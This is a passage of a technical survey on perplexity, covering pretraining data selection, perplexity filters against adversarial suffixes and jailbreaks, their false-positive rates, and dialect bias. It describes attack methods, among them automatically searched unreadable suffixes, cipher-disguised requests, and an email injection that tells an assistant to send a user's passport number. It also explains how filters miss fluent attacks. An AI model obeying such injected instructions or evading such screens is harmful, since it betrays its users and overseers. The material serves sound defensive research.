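Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, built a benchmark for comparing perplexity with other filters. It uses a fixed pool of web text and a fixed training recipe, so differences between models come from the choice of data. They applied each filter to a corpus already cleaned with rules and deduplication, then trained a 1.4B-parameter model on 28.8 billion tokens. The Core score is the average accuracy on 22 tasks, rescaled in the same way as the scores above.

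| Filter | Core score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the rules and deduplication | 27.5 |
| Asking a language model whether a page is useful | 28.6 |
| Low perplexity | 29.0 |
| Average of the model's top predictions | 29.2 |
| fastText quality classifier | 30.2 |

Filtering by perplexity gained 1.5 points, and filtering with the classifier gained 2.7. The classifier is a simple model, built with fastText software, that takes single words and pairs of neighbouring words as input. Li and colleagues trained it to separate random web pages from good examples, which were answers written for instruction-following models and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The classifier needs much less computation than their perplexity filter, which used a neural model with 154 million parameters.

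The two filters had different targets, so the comparison does not show that classifiers are better in principle. The perplexity model learned from Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, while the classifier used instruction answers and forum posts as its examples of good text. When Li and colleagues replaced those examples with Wikipedia, the Core score of a 6.9B model fell from 41.0 to 35.7. This 5.3-point drop is much larger than the 1.2-point difference between the classifier and the perplexity filter. Better examples could therefore explain part, perhaps all, of the classifier's advantage. A fair test would train a perplexity model on the same answers and posts, but Li and colleagues do not report one.

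One structural advantage of a classifier is that it learns from bad examples as well as good ones, while a perplexity model learns only from the target text.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not properly study variation between training runs, so a difference of a few tenths of a point between filters is weak evidence that one is better. The broad ranking is more reliable, since scores at the 1.4B size correlated at 0.96 with scores at 6.9B across ten ways of choosing data.

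### Where perplexity stands in 2026

In open pipelines for English, quality classifiers have largely replaced perplexity for selecting good pages. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a 2025 paper on these classifiers, calls them widely used. Li and colleagues note that Nemotron-CC and Olmo 2 built on their benchmark or their way of choosing data, and Olmo 3 likewise filters with rules and then classifiers. Perplexity is now used mainly for the narrower tasks described in the previous section, such as catching badly encoded pages and bad scans, and for corpora in languages with fewer resources. Closed developers publish only rough descriptions of how they choose text, so their methods are mostly unknown.

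A perplexity filter may bring no further improvement to a corpus that is already well curated. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) tested this on ClimbMix, a corpus of 400 billion tokens that Nvidia had selected from Common Crawl with several filters. They chose 2.6% of its documents by different methods and trained models of five sizes. Their perplexity filter kept documents in the middle range of perplexity, as Ankner and colleagues advise for filtered corpora, and used a reference model with 0.5 billion parameters. The table gives Core scores as percentages, averaged over three runs.

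| Selection method | 125M | 286M | 537M | 897M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.4 | 14.0 | 20.5 | 23.6 | 26.1 |
| Middle perplexity | 9.3 | 14.5 | 19.3 | 22.8 | 25.4 |
| fastText classifier | 10.4 | 13.6 | 20.1 | 22.5 | 24.7 |
| Best recipe found by AI search | 11.4 | 14.3 | 20.1 | 23.9 | 27.3 |

The perplexity filter did worse than random selection at four of the five sizes, though some of the gaps are within the noise. The classifier did no better, so the problem is not specific to perplexity. Once a corpus has passed through several filters, another strict filter mostly reduces its variety.

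The last row comes from selection programs that AI agents wrote and tested for Meng and colleagues. The two best programs use perplexity as only one of several scores, alongside document length, variety of wording and characters per token. One rewards low perplexity in proportion to how varied a document's wording is, so a page that repeats one phrase gains little from being predictable. Both also draw a third or a half of the documents at random to preserve variety. Even so, their advantage over random selection at 1.3B is 1.2 points, about as large as the variation between runs.

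Perplexity seems to be an even weaker signal for computer code. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compares the perplexity of code samples with estimates of how much each sample helps a model on particular programming tasks. Most samples had a perplexity below 4, so their scores were hard to tell apart. For most tasks, samples with low and high perplexity appeared more useful than those in the middle, but another task showed the opposite, and the differences were tiny throughout. These results agree with *ICLHerd* (2026), a paper on another selection method, which objects more generally that such scores measure how difficult a text is, while useful text can be easy or hard.

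### Choosing text for continued pretraining

More recently, developers have also used perplexity in continued pretraining, where they train a finished general model further on text from one field. The reference model can be the model they are about to train, so a high score marks text that this model does not yet predict well. That is more relevant to the developer than how closely a page resembles Wikipedia.

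Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity-Aware Data Scaling Law*, propose a formula for predicting how well such training will work. Ordinary scaling laws predict a model's loss on test text from the amount of training data. Theirs adds the mean and the spread of the data's perplexity scores:

test loss = E + C / (μᵃ × σᵇ × Dᵈ)

E is the loss that would remain however much data the model had, D is the amount of data, μ is the mean perplexity and σ is its spread. C and the exponents are fitted to experiments. The exponent a depends on σ, and b depends on μ, because a wider spread helps when the mean is low and can hurt when it is high. A plain cut-off does not account for this because it treats each document separately.

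To fit the formula, Liu and colleagues drew many subsets of biomedical text from PubMed, with different means and spreads, and trained on each. They fitted it to 90% of the subsets, and it predicted the results for the rest well. The fitted curve has a single best combination of mean and spread. Their selection method splits the corpus into chunks and starts with the chunk closest to the best mean. It then repeatedly adds whichever chunk brings the whole selection closest to the best combination, until it reaches the token limit.

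They tested the method on Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba. The table gives the average scores on ten medical benchmarks.

| Text for continued pretraining | Medical average |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 69.32 |
| Random selection | 71.34 |
| Lower perplexity than the optimum | 71.22 |
| Higher perplexity than the optimum | 70.56 |
| Selection by the formula | 72.48 |

The formula's advantage over random selection is 1.14 points, and most of it comes from two of the ten benchmarks. On one of these, GPQA-Med, the model trained on the formula's selection scored 63.16, while the original model and the models trained on the other three selections all scored 57.89. These scores match 12 and 11 correct answers out of 19, so the difference may be a single question. On the other eight benchmarks, the average gain is about 0.3 points. Training on the formula's selection did avoid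 the slight loss of general knowledge that often comes with specialised training. The model's average on three general benchmarks was 84.16, the same as the original model's, compared with 83.94 after random selection.

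## Can perplexity detect attacks in user inputs?

Perplexity can detect one kind of attack, the unreadable adversarial suffix. In the first tests, in 2023, perplexity filters caught nearly all of these suffixes, though a filter with a differently set threshold caught only 38% in a later test. Perplexity filters generally do not flag attacks worded in fluent language, according to the papers on these defences. In one of the 2023 tests, the filters also flagged 6% to 9% of ordinary prompts.

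### Why unreadable suffixes stand out

In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published a program that automatically searches for adversarial suffixes. It chooses suffixes by how well they get the model to comply, regardless of readability, so they usually come out as a jumble of word fragments, code and punctuation with very high perplexity.

A perplexity filter needs no examples of attacks and no list of forbidden topics. It also takes little compute, because the protected model already calculates next-token probabilities as it reads a message. A small model such as GPT-2 can do the scoring instead. The filter can detect only the adversarial suffix, so a harmful request in plain English passes and the protected model has to refuse it.

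### A fixed threshold and a classifier that uses length

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used Zou and colleagues' program to generate 1,407 prompts from 67 harmful requests, then measured the prompts' perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. All were above 200 except the prompts that contained the program's placeholder text, and those did not work as attacks.

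For comparison, they scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven public collections, including reading-comprehension questions, instructions, requests about code and conversations with GPT-4. Prompts in standard English mostly scored low, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were single words or short phrases from conversations, especially ones with non-English words, mathematics, code, misspellings or odd symbols. Google's report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) likewise lists code, web addresses and mathematics as text that naturally scores high. Some one-word replies, such as "yes" and "continue", got no score because GPT-2 had no earlier token to predict them from.

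Alon and Kamfonas compared two fixed thresholds with a classifier that uses both perplexity and length in tokens. They judged each by its F2 score, which combines missed attacks and false positives:

F2 = 5 × attacks caught / (5 × attacks caught + 4 × attacks missed + false positives)

A missed attack therefore counts four times as much as a false positive.

| Rule | F2, all attacks | F2, without human-written attacks |
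|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Classifier using perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

They don't report how many false positives the fixed thresholds produced, but we can estimate the numbers roughly from the F2 scores. The test set held about 26,000 ordinary prompts and 359 working suffix attacks. A threshold of 400 must have flagged roughly 250 of the ordinary prompts, a threshold of 1,000 a few dozen, and the classifier about one. Flagging 250 is only 1% of the ordinary prompts, but it means about two false positives for every three attacks. The false positive rate would probably be higher in a chat service, where short and odd messages are common, because only 4% of the ordinary prompts in the test came from conversations.

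The classifier uses LightGBM, software that combines many small decision trees. It caught 355 of the 359 suffix attacks. It did well because many of the ordinary prompts with very high perplexity were short, while every attack contained a full request and a long suffix. Accepting short messages despite high perplexity therefore removes most of the false positives. However, the same program generated the training and test attacks with the same settings, so the classifier may have learned lengths specific to those attacks.

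Alon and Kamfonas also collected 79 jailbreaks written by people, which are prompts that try to talk a model out of its restrictions. These jailbreaks had perplexity scores like those of ordinary text, and the classifier caught none of the 23 in the test set. Alon and Kamfonas suggest that the method might extend to other attacks made of bizarre strings, but they did not test this. They also note that they used only GPT-2 and the default version of the attack program, and that data closer to real use would be better.

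### Does the pattern come from the arithmetic?

Alon and Kamfonas plotted perplexity against length for their attack prompts. Longer prompts had lower perplexity, and the points fall close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes this as a power law. The post's writer, who worked with Anthropic's Claude, reproduced the pattern with GPT-2 and argued that it follows from how perplexity is calculated.

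The argument treats each prompt as a request of r tokens followed by a suffix of s tokens:

ln(perplexity of prompt) = [r × ln(perplexity of request) + s × ln(perplexity of suffix)] / (r + s)

If all suffixes are about the same length, longer prompts have longer requests, so the suffix has less weight in the average. A simulation used requests of 14.5 tokens on average with a perplexity of 10, and suffixes of 28 tokens with a perplexity of 25,000. The simulated points nearly overlapped the real ones, though this was judged by eye.

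The writer calls it a "big assumption" that the request barely affects the probabilities of the suffix's tokens. The argument works with a weaker assumption. If the suffix's perplexity is measured with the request in front of it, the formula is exact, because perplexity is an average over tokens given everything before them. The argument then only requires that this perplexity stay about the same as requests get longer.

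The formula also makes testable predictions. The table uses the writer's average values for everything except request length. The slope is the steepness of the curve on logarithmic axes, so at a slope of −5, for example, a prompt that is 1% longer has a perplexity about 5% lower.

| Tokens in request | Tokens in prompt | Predicted perplexity | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36 | 4,390 | −6.1 |
| 14 | 42 | 1,840 | −5.2 |
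| 32 | 60 | 385 | −3.7 |
| 172 | 200 | 30 | −1.1 |
| 972 | 1,000 | 12 | −0.2 |

The pattern is not a power law, which would have the same slope throughout. It looks straight only because Alon and Kamfonas' prompts cover a narrow range of lengths.

The predictions agree with the data in three respects. First, the formula predicts a score above 1,000 for prompts whose request is shorter than about 20 tokens. About 90% of prompts meet that condition under the writer's spread of request lengths, close to the share Alon and Kamfonas report. This is weak support, because the writer chose the values to match similar data. The other two checks are stronger evidence because they concern much longer prompts than the simulation covered. The writer found that long attack prompts follow a shallower line than short ones and interpreted them as a separate population, but the formula predicts a single curve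 that flattens. The writer also found that prompts with and without a suffix become hard to tell apart near 1,000 tokens, where the formula gives scores of 12 with a suffix and 10 without.

The writer's explanation therefore seems right for the attack prompts. It does not cover ordinary prompts, because they have no suffix, but short texts of any kind tend to get more extreme scores.

Alon and Kamfonas' classifier can still help, because a prompt's length indicates how much the rest of the prompt could have diluted a suffix's effect on perplexity. But the boundary it learned depends on the lengths of the requests and suffixes in its training data, so a developer whose users send long documents would need a different one. Scoring parts of a prompt separately addresses dilution more directly.

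### Scoring ten tokens at a time

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested one perplexity filter that scores the whole prompt and another that scores it in windows. The windowed filter splits a prompt into consecutive ten-token windows and flags the prompt if any window scores above the threshold, so a long request does not hide an adversarial suffix.

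They tested suffixes from Zou and colleagues' program on five open models with 6 or 7 billion parameters. The windowed filter caught every attack. The whole-prompt filter missed 1% of the attacks on ChatGLM and none on the other four models.

Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests without suffixes. For the windowed filter, they used the highest perplexity of any window in those prompts. No AdvBench request could exceed these thresholds, so the absence of false positives on AdvBench does not show how the filters treat other prompts. The fairer test used AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions. The table gives the share of these that each filter flagged.

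| Model | Whole prompt | Ten-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

Jain and colleagues summarise this as about one prompt in ten and call dropping that many "untenable". They see more value in a filter that sends suspicious prompts to other defences or helps identify malicious users.

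The false positive rates are high mainly because AlpacaEval prompts differ from AdvBench requests. AdvBench requests are plainly worded English sentences that ask for something harmful, while ordinary instructions are much more varied. If the two collections were alike, a threshold set at the highest of n scores would flag only about one new prompt in n + 1, or 0.2% for a collection of 500. A developer who sets the threshold this way should therefore use a sample of real messages.

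Checking a prompt in windows can also add false positives because a longer prompt has more windows that could exceed the threshold. If each window of an ordinary prompt had an independent 1% chance of exceeding it, a prompt with six windows would have a 6% chance of being flagged, and one with 30 windows would have a 26% chance.

A threshold set at the highest perplexity in a collection also depends on a single prompt. One strange request can raise the threshold far above the perplexity of the others and let many attacks through. This may have happened in *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 13 defences. *SoK* tested the same kind of whole-prompt filter, with Llama-2-7B as the reference model, and set the threshold at the highest perplexity in another collection of harmful requests. The filter caught only 38% of prompts with unreadable suffixes. The different reference model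 and the newly generated suffixes could also have contributed to this low rate.

Wang and colleagues also tried eight other sets of attack prompts, and the filter flagged none of them. They conclude that the approach works only against unreadable suffixes. The filter had the lowest false positive rate of the 13 defences on harmless prompts that sound harmful, but this was an easy test because such prompts are fluent.

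### Finding the suffix token by token

Windows have fixed boundaries, so a window can contain both the end of the request and the start of the suffix. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead labels each token as ordinary text or part of a suffix. The method also considers neighbouring tokens to avoid flagging a single rare word.

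It chooses the set of labels with the lowest total cost, which has three parts:

- Each token labelled ordinary costs its negative log-probability under a language model. Each token labelled as suffix costs what it would if the suffix were random, with every printable token equally likely.
- Each change of label between neighbouring tokens costs a fixed amount, λ.
- Each suffix label costs a further amount, μ, which expresses how common the developer expects attacks to be. A negative μ makes suffix labels cheaper.

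For example, suppose the model gives a token a probability of one in a million, and there are 50,000 printable tokens. The penalty is 13.8 for labelling the token ordinary and 10.8 for labelling it as suffix. Hu and colleagues' default μ of −1 lowers the suffix penalty to 9.8, which is 4.0 less than the ordinary one. Each change of label adds λ, which they set to 20 by default. A rare name in the middle of an ordinary sentence keeps the ordinary label, because labelling it as suffix would take two changes and add 40. But if a message ends with 20 such tokens, labelling them all as suffix lowers the total penalty by 80 and adds only 20 for the single change, so the method flags them.

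λ determines how much a token's neighbours affect its label. At zero, the method labels each token separately. At a very high value, all tokens must have the same label, and the method becomes a test of the whole prompt's average. The method always ignores the first token's score because that score often caused false alarms.

A second version calculates the probability that each token belongs to a suffix and the probability that the message contains one. Both versions take time proportional to the message's length and work with the smallest GPT-2, which runs on an ordinary processor.

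Hu and colleagues tested 107 requests with suffixes from Zou and colleagues' program and 107 without. Both versions classified every prompt correctly. The first version found 98% of the suffix tokens, and 89% of the tokens it flagged belonged to a suffix. The main advantage of flagging individual tokens over averaging across the whole prompt is that a developer can see which part of a message caused the alarm and check whether it is gibberish or, for example, a chemical formula.

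The perfect score is limited evidence of how well the method would work in practice. The clean prompts were plain English requests, without the code, foreign words and one-word replies that caused trouble for Alon and Kamfonas. Even for prompts like these, no false positives among 107 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of almost 3%. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes suffixes have high perplexity and form continuous runs, and that it might need revising if attackers generate them differently.

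The LessWrong post proposes another token-level score. It takes a token's surprisal (its negative log-probability), subtracts the entropy at that point (the average surprisal under the model's predictions), and divides the result by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. A rare surname after "my name is" has high surprisal, but so would most names, so the entropy is also high and offsets some of the surprisal. In the post's plots, tokens in requests typically score about −0.2 and tokens in suffixes about 0.5. The writer did not test the score as a detector, so its false positive rate is unknown.

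### A harder test

The early tests compared gibberish mostly with clean English. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) used a harder comparison in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*. They collected 1,012 prompts with machine-optimised suffixes of several kinds, some much more readable than others. They also chose 1,012 harmless prompts, in several languages, with perplexity scores similar to those of the more readable attacks.

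They measured how often a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, where 50% is chance. Across six open models, whole-prompt perplexity did so 46% to 51% of the time, and the best window for each model did so 77% to 91% of the time. Whole-prompt perplexity was near chance because of how they chose the harmless prompts, so its result does not estimate how such a filter would perform in use. That choice does make the comparison with windows informative, because the whole-prompt average could not help detect the attacks.

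The best window width was one token for two of the models, ten for three and fifteen for one. Windows of 20 tokens consistently did worse, because they mixed more of the ordinary request into the average. False positives were also common. For Llama-2-7B, between a third and almost half of the prompts that the windowed filters flagged were harmless, although half of all the prompts were attacks.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues got better results with a running total. Their detector compares each token's entropy with the typical entropy of the system prompt, the developer's fixed instructions to the model. It adds the difference to the total, which can't fall below zero, and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. Much as in Hu and colleagues' method, brief spikes fade while a long run of unusual tokens accumulates. The detector also doesn't require choosing a window width.

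On Llama-2-7B, this detector ranked the attack higher 88% of the time, compared with 77% for the best window. Using a running total of surprisal instead of entropy raised this to 92%. Perplexity filters also use surprisal but average it, so the averaging caused much of their weakness on this test.

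## How often do input screens stop ordinary messages?

In tests on ordinary prompts and emails, perplexity-based input screens have wrongly flagged from none to about 16% of them, depending mainly on the threshold and the kind of text. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, most alarms are false even at a false positive rate of 0.04%.

### NVIDIA's two rules

NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's toolkit for adding safety checks to applications built on language models. In its documentation, *Jailbreak Protection* describes two perplexity rules, both of which use GPT-2-large as the reference model.

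The prefix and suffix rule scores the beginning and end of a message separately and flags the message if either has a perplexity above 1,845.65. Like scoring in windows, this keeps a long request from hiding a suffix. The rule applies only to messages of more than 20 words, which excludes very short messages that often get extreme scores.

NVIDIA scored 50 prompts with machine-optimised suffixes and set the threshold at the second-lowest score. It reports that the rule catches 49 of the 50 attacks, or 98%. A threshold set this way would catch 49 of the 50 however easy or hard the attacks were to detect. For new attacks from the same program with the same settings, the expected rate is 49/51, or 96%, but the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be as low as 91%.

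NVIDIA did not use harmless messages to set the threshold, so its false positive rate of 0.04%, or one message in 2,500, is not circular in this way. It measured the rate on harmless prompts from three collections that also contain attacks or harmful requests, plus 1,000 prompts from Dolly, a collection of instructions written by people. NVIDIA does not give the total number of harmless prompts, but unless it is in the tens of thousands, the rate is based on only a few flagged messages.

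The other rule divides a message's length by its perplexity and flags the message if the result is above 89.79. It targets low perplexity instead of high, flagging long messages that GPT-2 predicts easily. Many jailbreaks written by people fit this description. The rule catches 31.19% of the jailbreaks in NVIDIA's collection and flags 7.44% of the harmless prompts. A harmless prompt has the highest ratio in the collection, 3,419. If length means characters, 1,800 characters of clear prose (about 300 words) with a perplexity of 20 would trigger the rule. NVIDIA reviewed the false positives and found some mislabelled examples and many prompts that resembled a developer's system instructions.

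NVIDIA's example configuration turns on both rules. A developer who copies it should expect a false positive rate of at least 7.44% on messages like NVIDIA's, not 0.04%.

### Code and languages other than English

NVIDIA warns that both rules are intended only for English and will produce significantly more false positives on other languages and on code, but it gives no figures. The warning makes sense for the prefix and suffix rule, because GPT-2 was trained mainly on English web pages and gives low probabilities to much other text.

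It is less obvious that the length rule would stop ordinary messages, because a higher perplexity makes an alarm less likely. Repetitive code could still trigger the rule because it is easy to predict. Text in some languages could too, because of how the tokenizer splits it. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) note in *Broken-Token* that GPT-2 needs six tokens for a three-character Chinese phrase. Once the model has the first fragment of a character, the next may be easy to predict, which lowers the perplexity.

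The prefix and suffix rule also counts words by the spaces between them. Chinese, Japanese and Thai are normally written without spaces between words, so a long message in one of these languages may count as fewer than 20 words and skip the check. This would avoid a false alarm if the message is ordinary, but would also let an attack through.

Zychlinski and Kainan, who work at the software company JFrog, propose a test that needs less computation because it doesn't use a language model. It measures the average number of characters per token, which drops when someone disguises a request with a cipher. In their example, a passage of 613 characters takes 128 tokens in plain English and 294 after a cipher shifts every letter by three places. On about 20,000 English prompts and their encoded versions, the test was at least 99% accurate, while perplexity alone did not clearly separate the two.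 But ordinary Chinese and Arabic also have few characters per token, so the method needs a second tokenizer to recognise such scripts first.

### Higher rates in other tests

Other researchers have measured much higher rates than NVIDIA's 0.04%. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested a GPT-2 filter on two groups of harmless prompts, nearly 20,000 in total. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in AdvBench. Their accuracy and detection figures imply that the filter flagged about 9.7% of one group and 14.6% of the other, close to the one in ten that Jain and colleagues reported. In the second group, the filter raised about 1,500 false alarms and caught roughly one of 376 attacks, most of which were readable text.

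Both this test and NVIDIA's used a version of GPT-2 and included prompts from Dolly, so the gap probably comes mostly from the thresholds and from NVIDIA's decision to skip short messages.

A developer who sets the threshold from a sample of harmless text can aim for a particular rate of false alarms. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) suggests flagging no more than, say, 1% of the sample. *PVDetector* (2026) reports a test of a perplexity filter for a cooking assistant, with the threshold set this way from 100 harmless queries. The filter flagged 2.88%, 2.46% or 0.34% of the remaining harmless queries, depending on which of three models scored them.

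These rates average 1.9%, almost twice the target, which is about what to expect from a sample of 100. If the threshold is the second-highest score, only one query in the sample exceeds it, but on average about two in every 101 new queries will. A larger sample would fix this, but it would not help with messages unlike those in the sample. These queries were unusually uniform because a language model wrote them all for one assistant.

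Long documents make the target harder to meet if the filter scores them in windows, because each window adds another chance of a false alarm. In an example from *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), a paper on another kind of detector, a false-alarm rate of 1% per window becomes 98% for a 2,000-word document with 402 windows. Keeping the rate for the whole document at 1% would require a rate of about 0.0025% per window, or one false alarm in 40,000 windows.

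### Google's tests on retrieved emails

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes Google's test of a perplexity filter on emails that its Gemini models retrieve for users. The filter was meant to stop indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in a document that the model will later read. For example, a user might ask for a summary of the latest email, and the email might contain an instruction to send the user's passport number to the attacker. The filter scores only the retrieved email, and Gemini refuses to respond if the score is too high.

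The researchers set the threshold using harmless emails. Their benign test set combined each of 1,000 spam emails with ten user prompts. The filter ignores the prompts, so the set has 1,000 distinct cases rather than 10,000, and a false positive rate of 1% means the filter wrongly flags about ten emails. The table gives results for attacks that end in random tokens.

| Model under attack | Attacks detected | Harmless emails flagged |
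|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 75% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68% | 1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with attacks developed on Gemma 2 | 90% | 0.56% |

Scoring the emails in windows worked best when each window was 20 tokens wide. At that width, the filter detected 81% of attacks with no false positives and 90.5% with a false positive rate of 0.5%. The filter detected none of the attacks from two other programs, which write readable instructions.

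Google's researchers think the filter might need no extra computation if it reuses the probabilities that Gemini calculates anyway. Each new version of Gemini would then need a new threshold.

They doubt that one threshold and one window size can suit every topic, because code, links and mathematics naturally score high. Spam often contains links but probably little code or mathematics, so their low rates are weak evidence about a programmer's inbox.

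A later test on Gemini 2.0 used calendar invitations and a threshold with a 1% false positive rate, which the researchers call high. The most successful random-token attack still worked 97.8% of the time, compared with 98.6% without the filter. This is compatible with the detection rates above because those are averages over many attacks, while this figure is for the best attack in a batch, and an attacker needs only one that gets past the filter.

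### Which products use perplexity

Perplexity screens are still available in 2026, though often as an option. ZeroClaw's *Perplexity Filter (Opt-In)* (2026) describes a filter for AI agent software that is off by default, for compatibility and predictable speed. It scores the end of a message without a language model, based on which types of character follow one another, and also checks the share of punctuation and mixtures of letters, digits and symbols. Docs.rs' *Module perplexity* describes a software library that does much the same. Such filters are very fast, but they could easily flag a message that ends in a line of code or a long web address.

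Other products use trained models for similar work. The toolkit LLM Guard, which *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests as a defence, has a trained scanner for gibberish. Meta's *Prompt Guard 2* is a classifier that labels prompts as harmless or malicious. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a check in which a language model judges whether an agent's actions match what the user wanted. In *Guarding LLMs With a Layered Prompt Injection Representation*, Kongmanee and Thanapattheerakul of the security company Trend Micro found that perplexity missed some attacks, and built a classifier to complement it.

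NVIDIA still offers its perplexity rules, along with its own classifier. IORails, one of the toolkit's two engines, does not run the rules because of how NVIDIA packaged the software they depend on, not because of the rules' error rates.

Perplexity filters were originally attractive because they need little computation. NVIDIA's *Using Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* presents its perplexity rules as a fast, lightweight alternative to having a language model check every message. Small classifiers have weakened this argument. In *PVDetector*'s timings, the perplexity filter took 0.11 seconds per message, while Prompt Guard 2 and another trained classifier each took about 0.05. NVIDIA's rules average 0.12 seconds on a graphics processor in the kind of set-up it recommends, but about two seconds on an ordinary processor.

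### Why most alarms are false

A false positive rate is a share of harmless messages. A developer who has to act on alarms needs a different number, the share of alarms that are real, which also depends on how common attacks are:

share of alarms that are real = (d × a) / (d × a + f × (1 − a))

Here a is the share of messages that are attacks, d is the share of attacks detected, and f is the false positive rate. Suppose a service receives a million messages, 100 of which contain an unreadable suffix, and its filter correctly flags 98 of those 100. The number of false alarms depends on f.

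| False positive rate | Example | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | NVIDIA's prefix and suffix rule | 400 | 1 in 5 |
| 1% | A common target | 9,999 | 1 in 103 |
| 2.88% | *PVDetector*'s highest result | 28,797 | 1 in 295 |
| 10% | Roughly the rate in two tests of ordinary prompts | 99,990 | 1 in 1,021 |

Catching all 100 attacks would add only two true alarms, so better detection would hardly change these shares. For half the alarms to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

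Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, call this the base rate problem and argue that prompt injection detectors need extremely low false positive rates. They compared trained detectors at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Their own detector caught 65% of attacks, and the best earlier one caught 9%. In this example, their detector would still raise about 1,000 false alarms and 65 correct ones, so replacing perplexity with a classifier does not remove the problem.

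The result also depends on the assumed number of attacks. If one message in 100 were an attack, the prefix and suffix rule would give 9,800 true alarms and about 400 false ones. A service that is attacked often therefore has more reason to trust an alarm than one that is rarely attacked.

The number of false alarms also depends on the mix of ordinary messages. Suppose a tenth of them are code or in languages other than English, and the screen flags 5% of those but only 0.04% of the rest. False alarms per million messages then rise from 400 to about 5,360, and 93% of them are on messages in code or other languages. People who write in some dialects could also get more false alarms than others.

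### What a false alarm costs

How much a false alarm harms the user depends on what the service does with the flagged message. In NVIDIA's tutorial, the screen blocks the message and the user sees "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that." The user can't tell from this reply what was wrong, and someone who has pasted in an error log can't easily rephrase it. In the example above, blocking stops about four ordinary messages for each attack at a false positive rate of 0.04%, and about 1,000 at 10%. The lower rate might be acceptable if a successful attack could do serious harm, but the higher rate would make most services unusable for many people.

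If NVIDIA's software can't reach the detector, it lets the message through and logs the failure. An outage therefore doesn't block ordinary messages, but it removes the protection without any sign to the user.

A warning is less disruptive than a block, but its usefulness depends on who reads it. If the attack is in an email, the reader is the intended victim and can decide not to let the assistant act on it. Users who typed the attack themselves learn only that they should try a different suffix. People may also stop reading warnings if nearly all of them are false alarms.

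The least disruptive response is to send flagged messages to a second, more expensive check. Zizzo and colleagues suggest that guardrails could return "unsure" as well as "safe" or "unsafe", and "unsure" suits a message with high perplexity. In the example, about 500 messages would need a second check at a false positive rate of 0.04%, and about 100,000 at 10%. Ordinary users whose messages passed the second check would notice only a short delay.

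How many harmless messages are cleared depends on the checker. When Google asked Gemini itself whether a prompt contained an injection, Gemini 1.5 Flash flagged none of the harmless emails and Pro flagged 2%. If Pro's mistakes were unrelated to those of the perplexity filter, it would wrongly stop about eight of the 400 messages in the example. Google's researchers also adapted a checker from a model for detecting harmful content. It flagged 82% of the harmless emails in the Flash tests and 31% in the Pro tests. The researchers suggest that spam resembles the content this checker had learned to detect.

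Running a second check only on flagged messages also limits what the system can catch, because fluent attacks pass the perplexity screen. A developer who wants to catch those attacks has to run the second check on every message, and the perplexity screen then adds little.

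## Whose writing gets high perplexity?

Language models give text in African American English (AAE) higher perplexity than text with the same meaning in standard American English. In the most direct comparison, it was about 1.7 to 3 times as high. Other dialects of English show gaps too, but for several of them the only measurements use program-generated text. The evidence on social class is weaker. Non-native writers may have the opposite problem, since some of their writing gets unusually low perplexity.

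### The same meaning in different dialects

Both topic and dialect affect perplexity, so the clearest tests compare a dialect text with a standard version that means the same thing. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, used three collections of such pairs and divided each dialect text's perplexity by its standard version's. Yang took the median ratio for each of 23 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and reports the median of those medians.

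| Text compared with standard English | Sentences changed by rule | Tweets | Reasoning problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 3.13 | 2.89 | 1.65 |
| Appalachian English | 2.10 | | |
| Chicano English | 1.46 | | |
| Indian English | 3.99 | | |
| Singaporean English | 4.92 | | |
| Standard English, 5% of characters deleted | 3.52 | 3.06 | 1.43 |
| Standard English, 15% of characters deleted | 12.53 | 9.64 | 2.06 |

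The dialect text in the three collections came from different sources. In the first, a program applied grammatical rules to standard sentences. The tweets were originally in AAE, and people rewrote them in standard English. For the reasoning problems, AAE speakers rewrote standard questions about mathematics, logic, planning and programming. The AAE version had the higher perplexity in 92% of the tweet pairs and 96% of the reasoning pairs, so the gap is not due to a few unusual texts.

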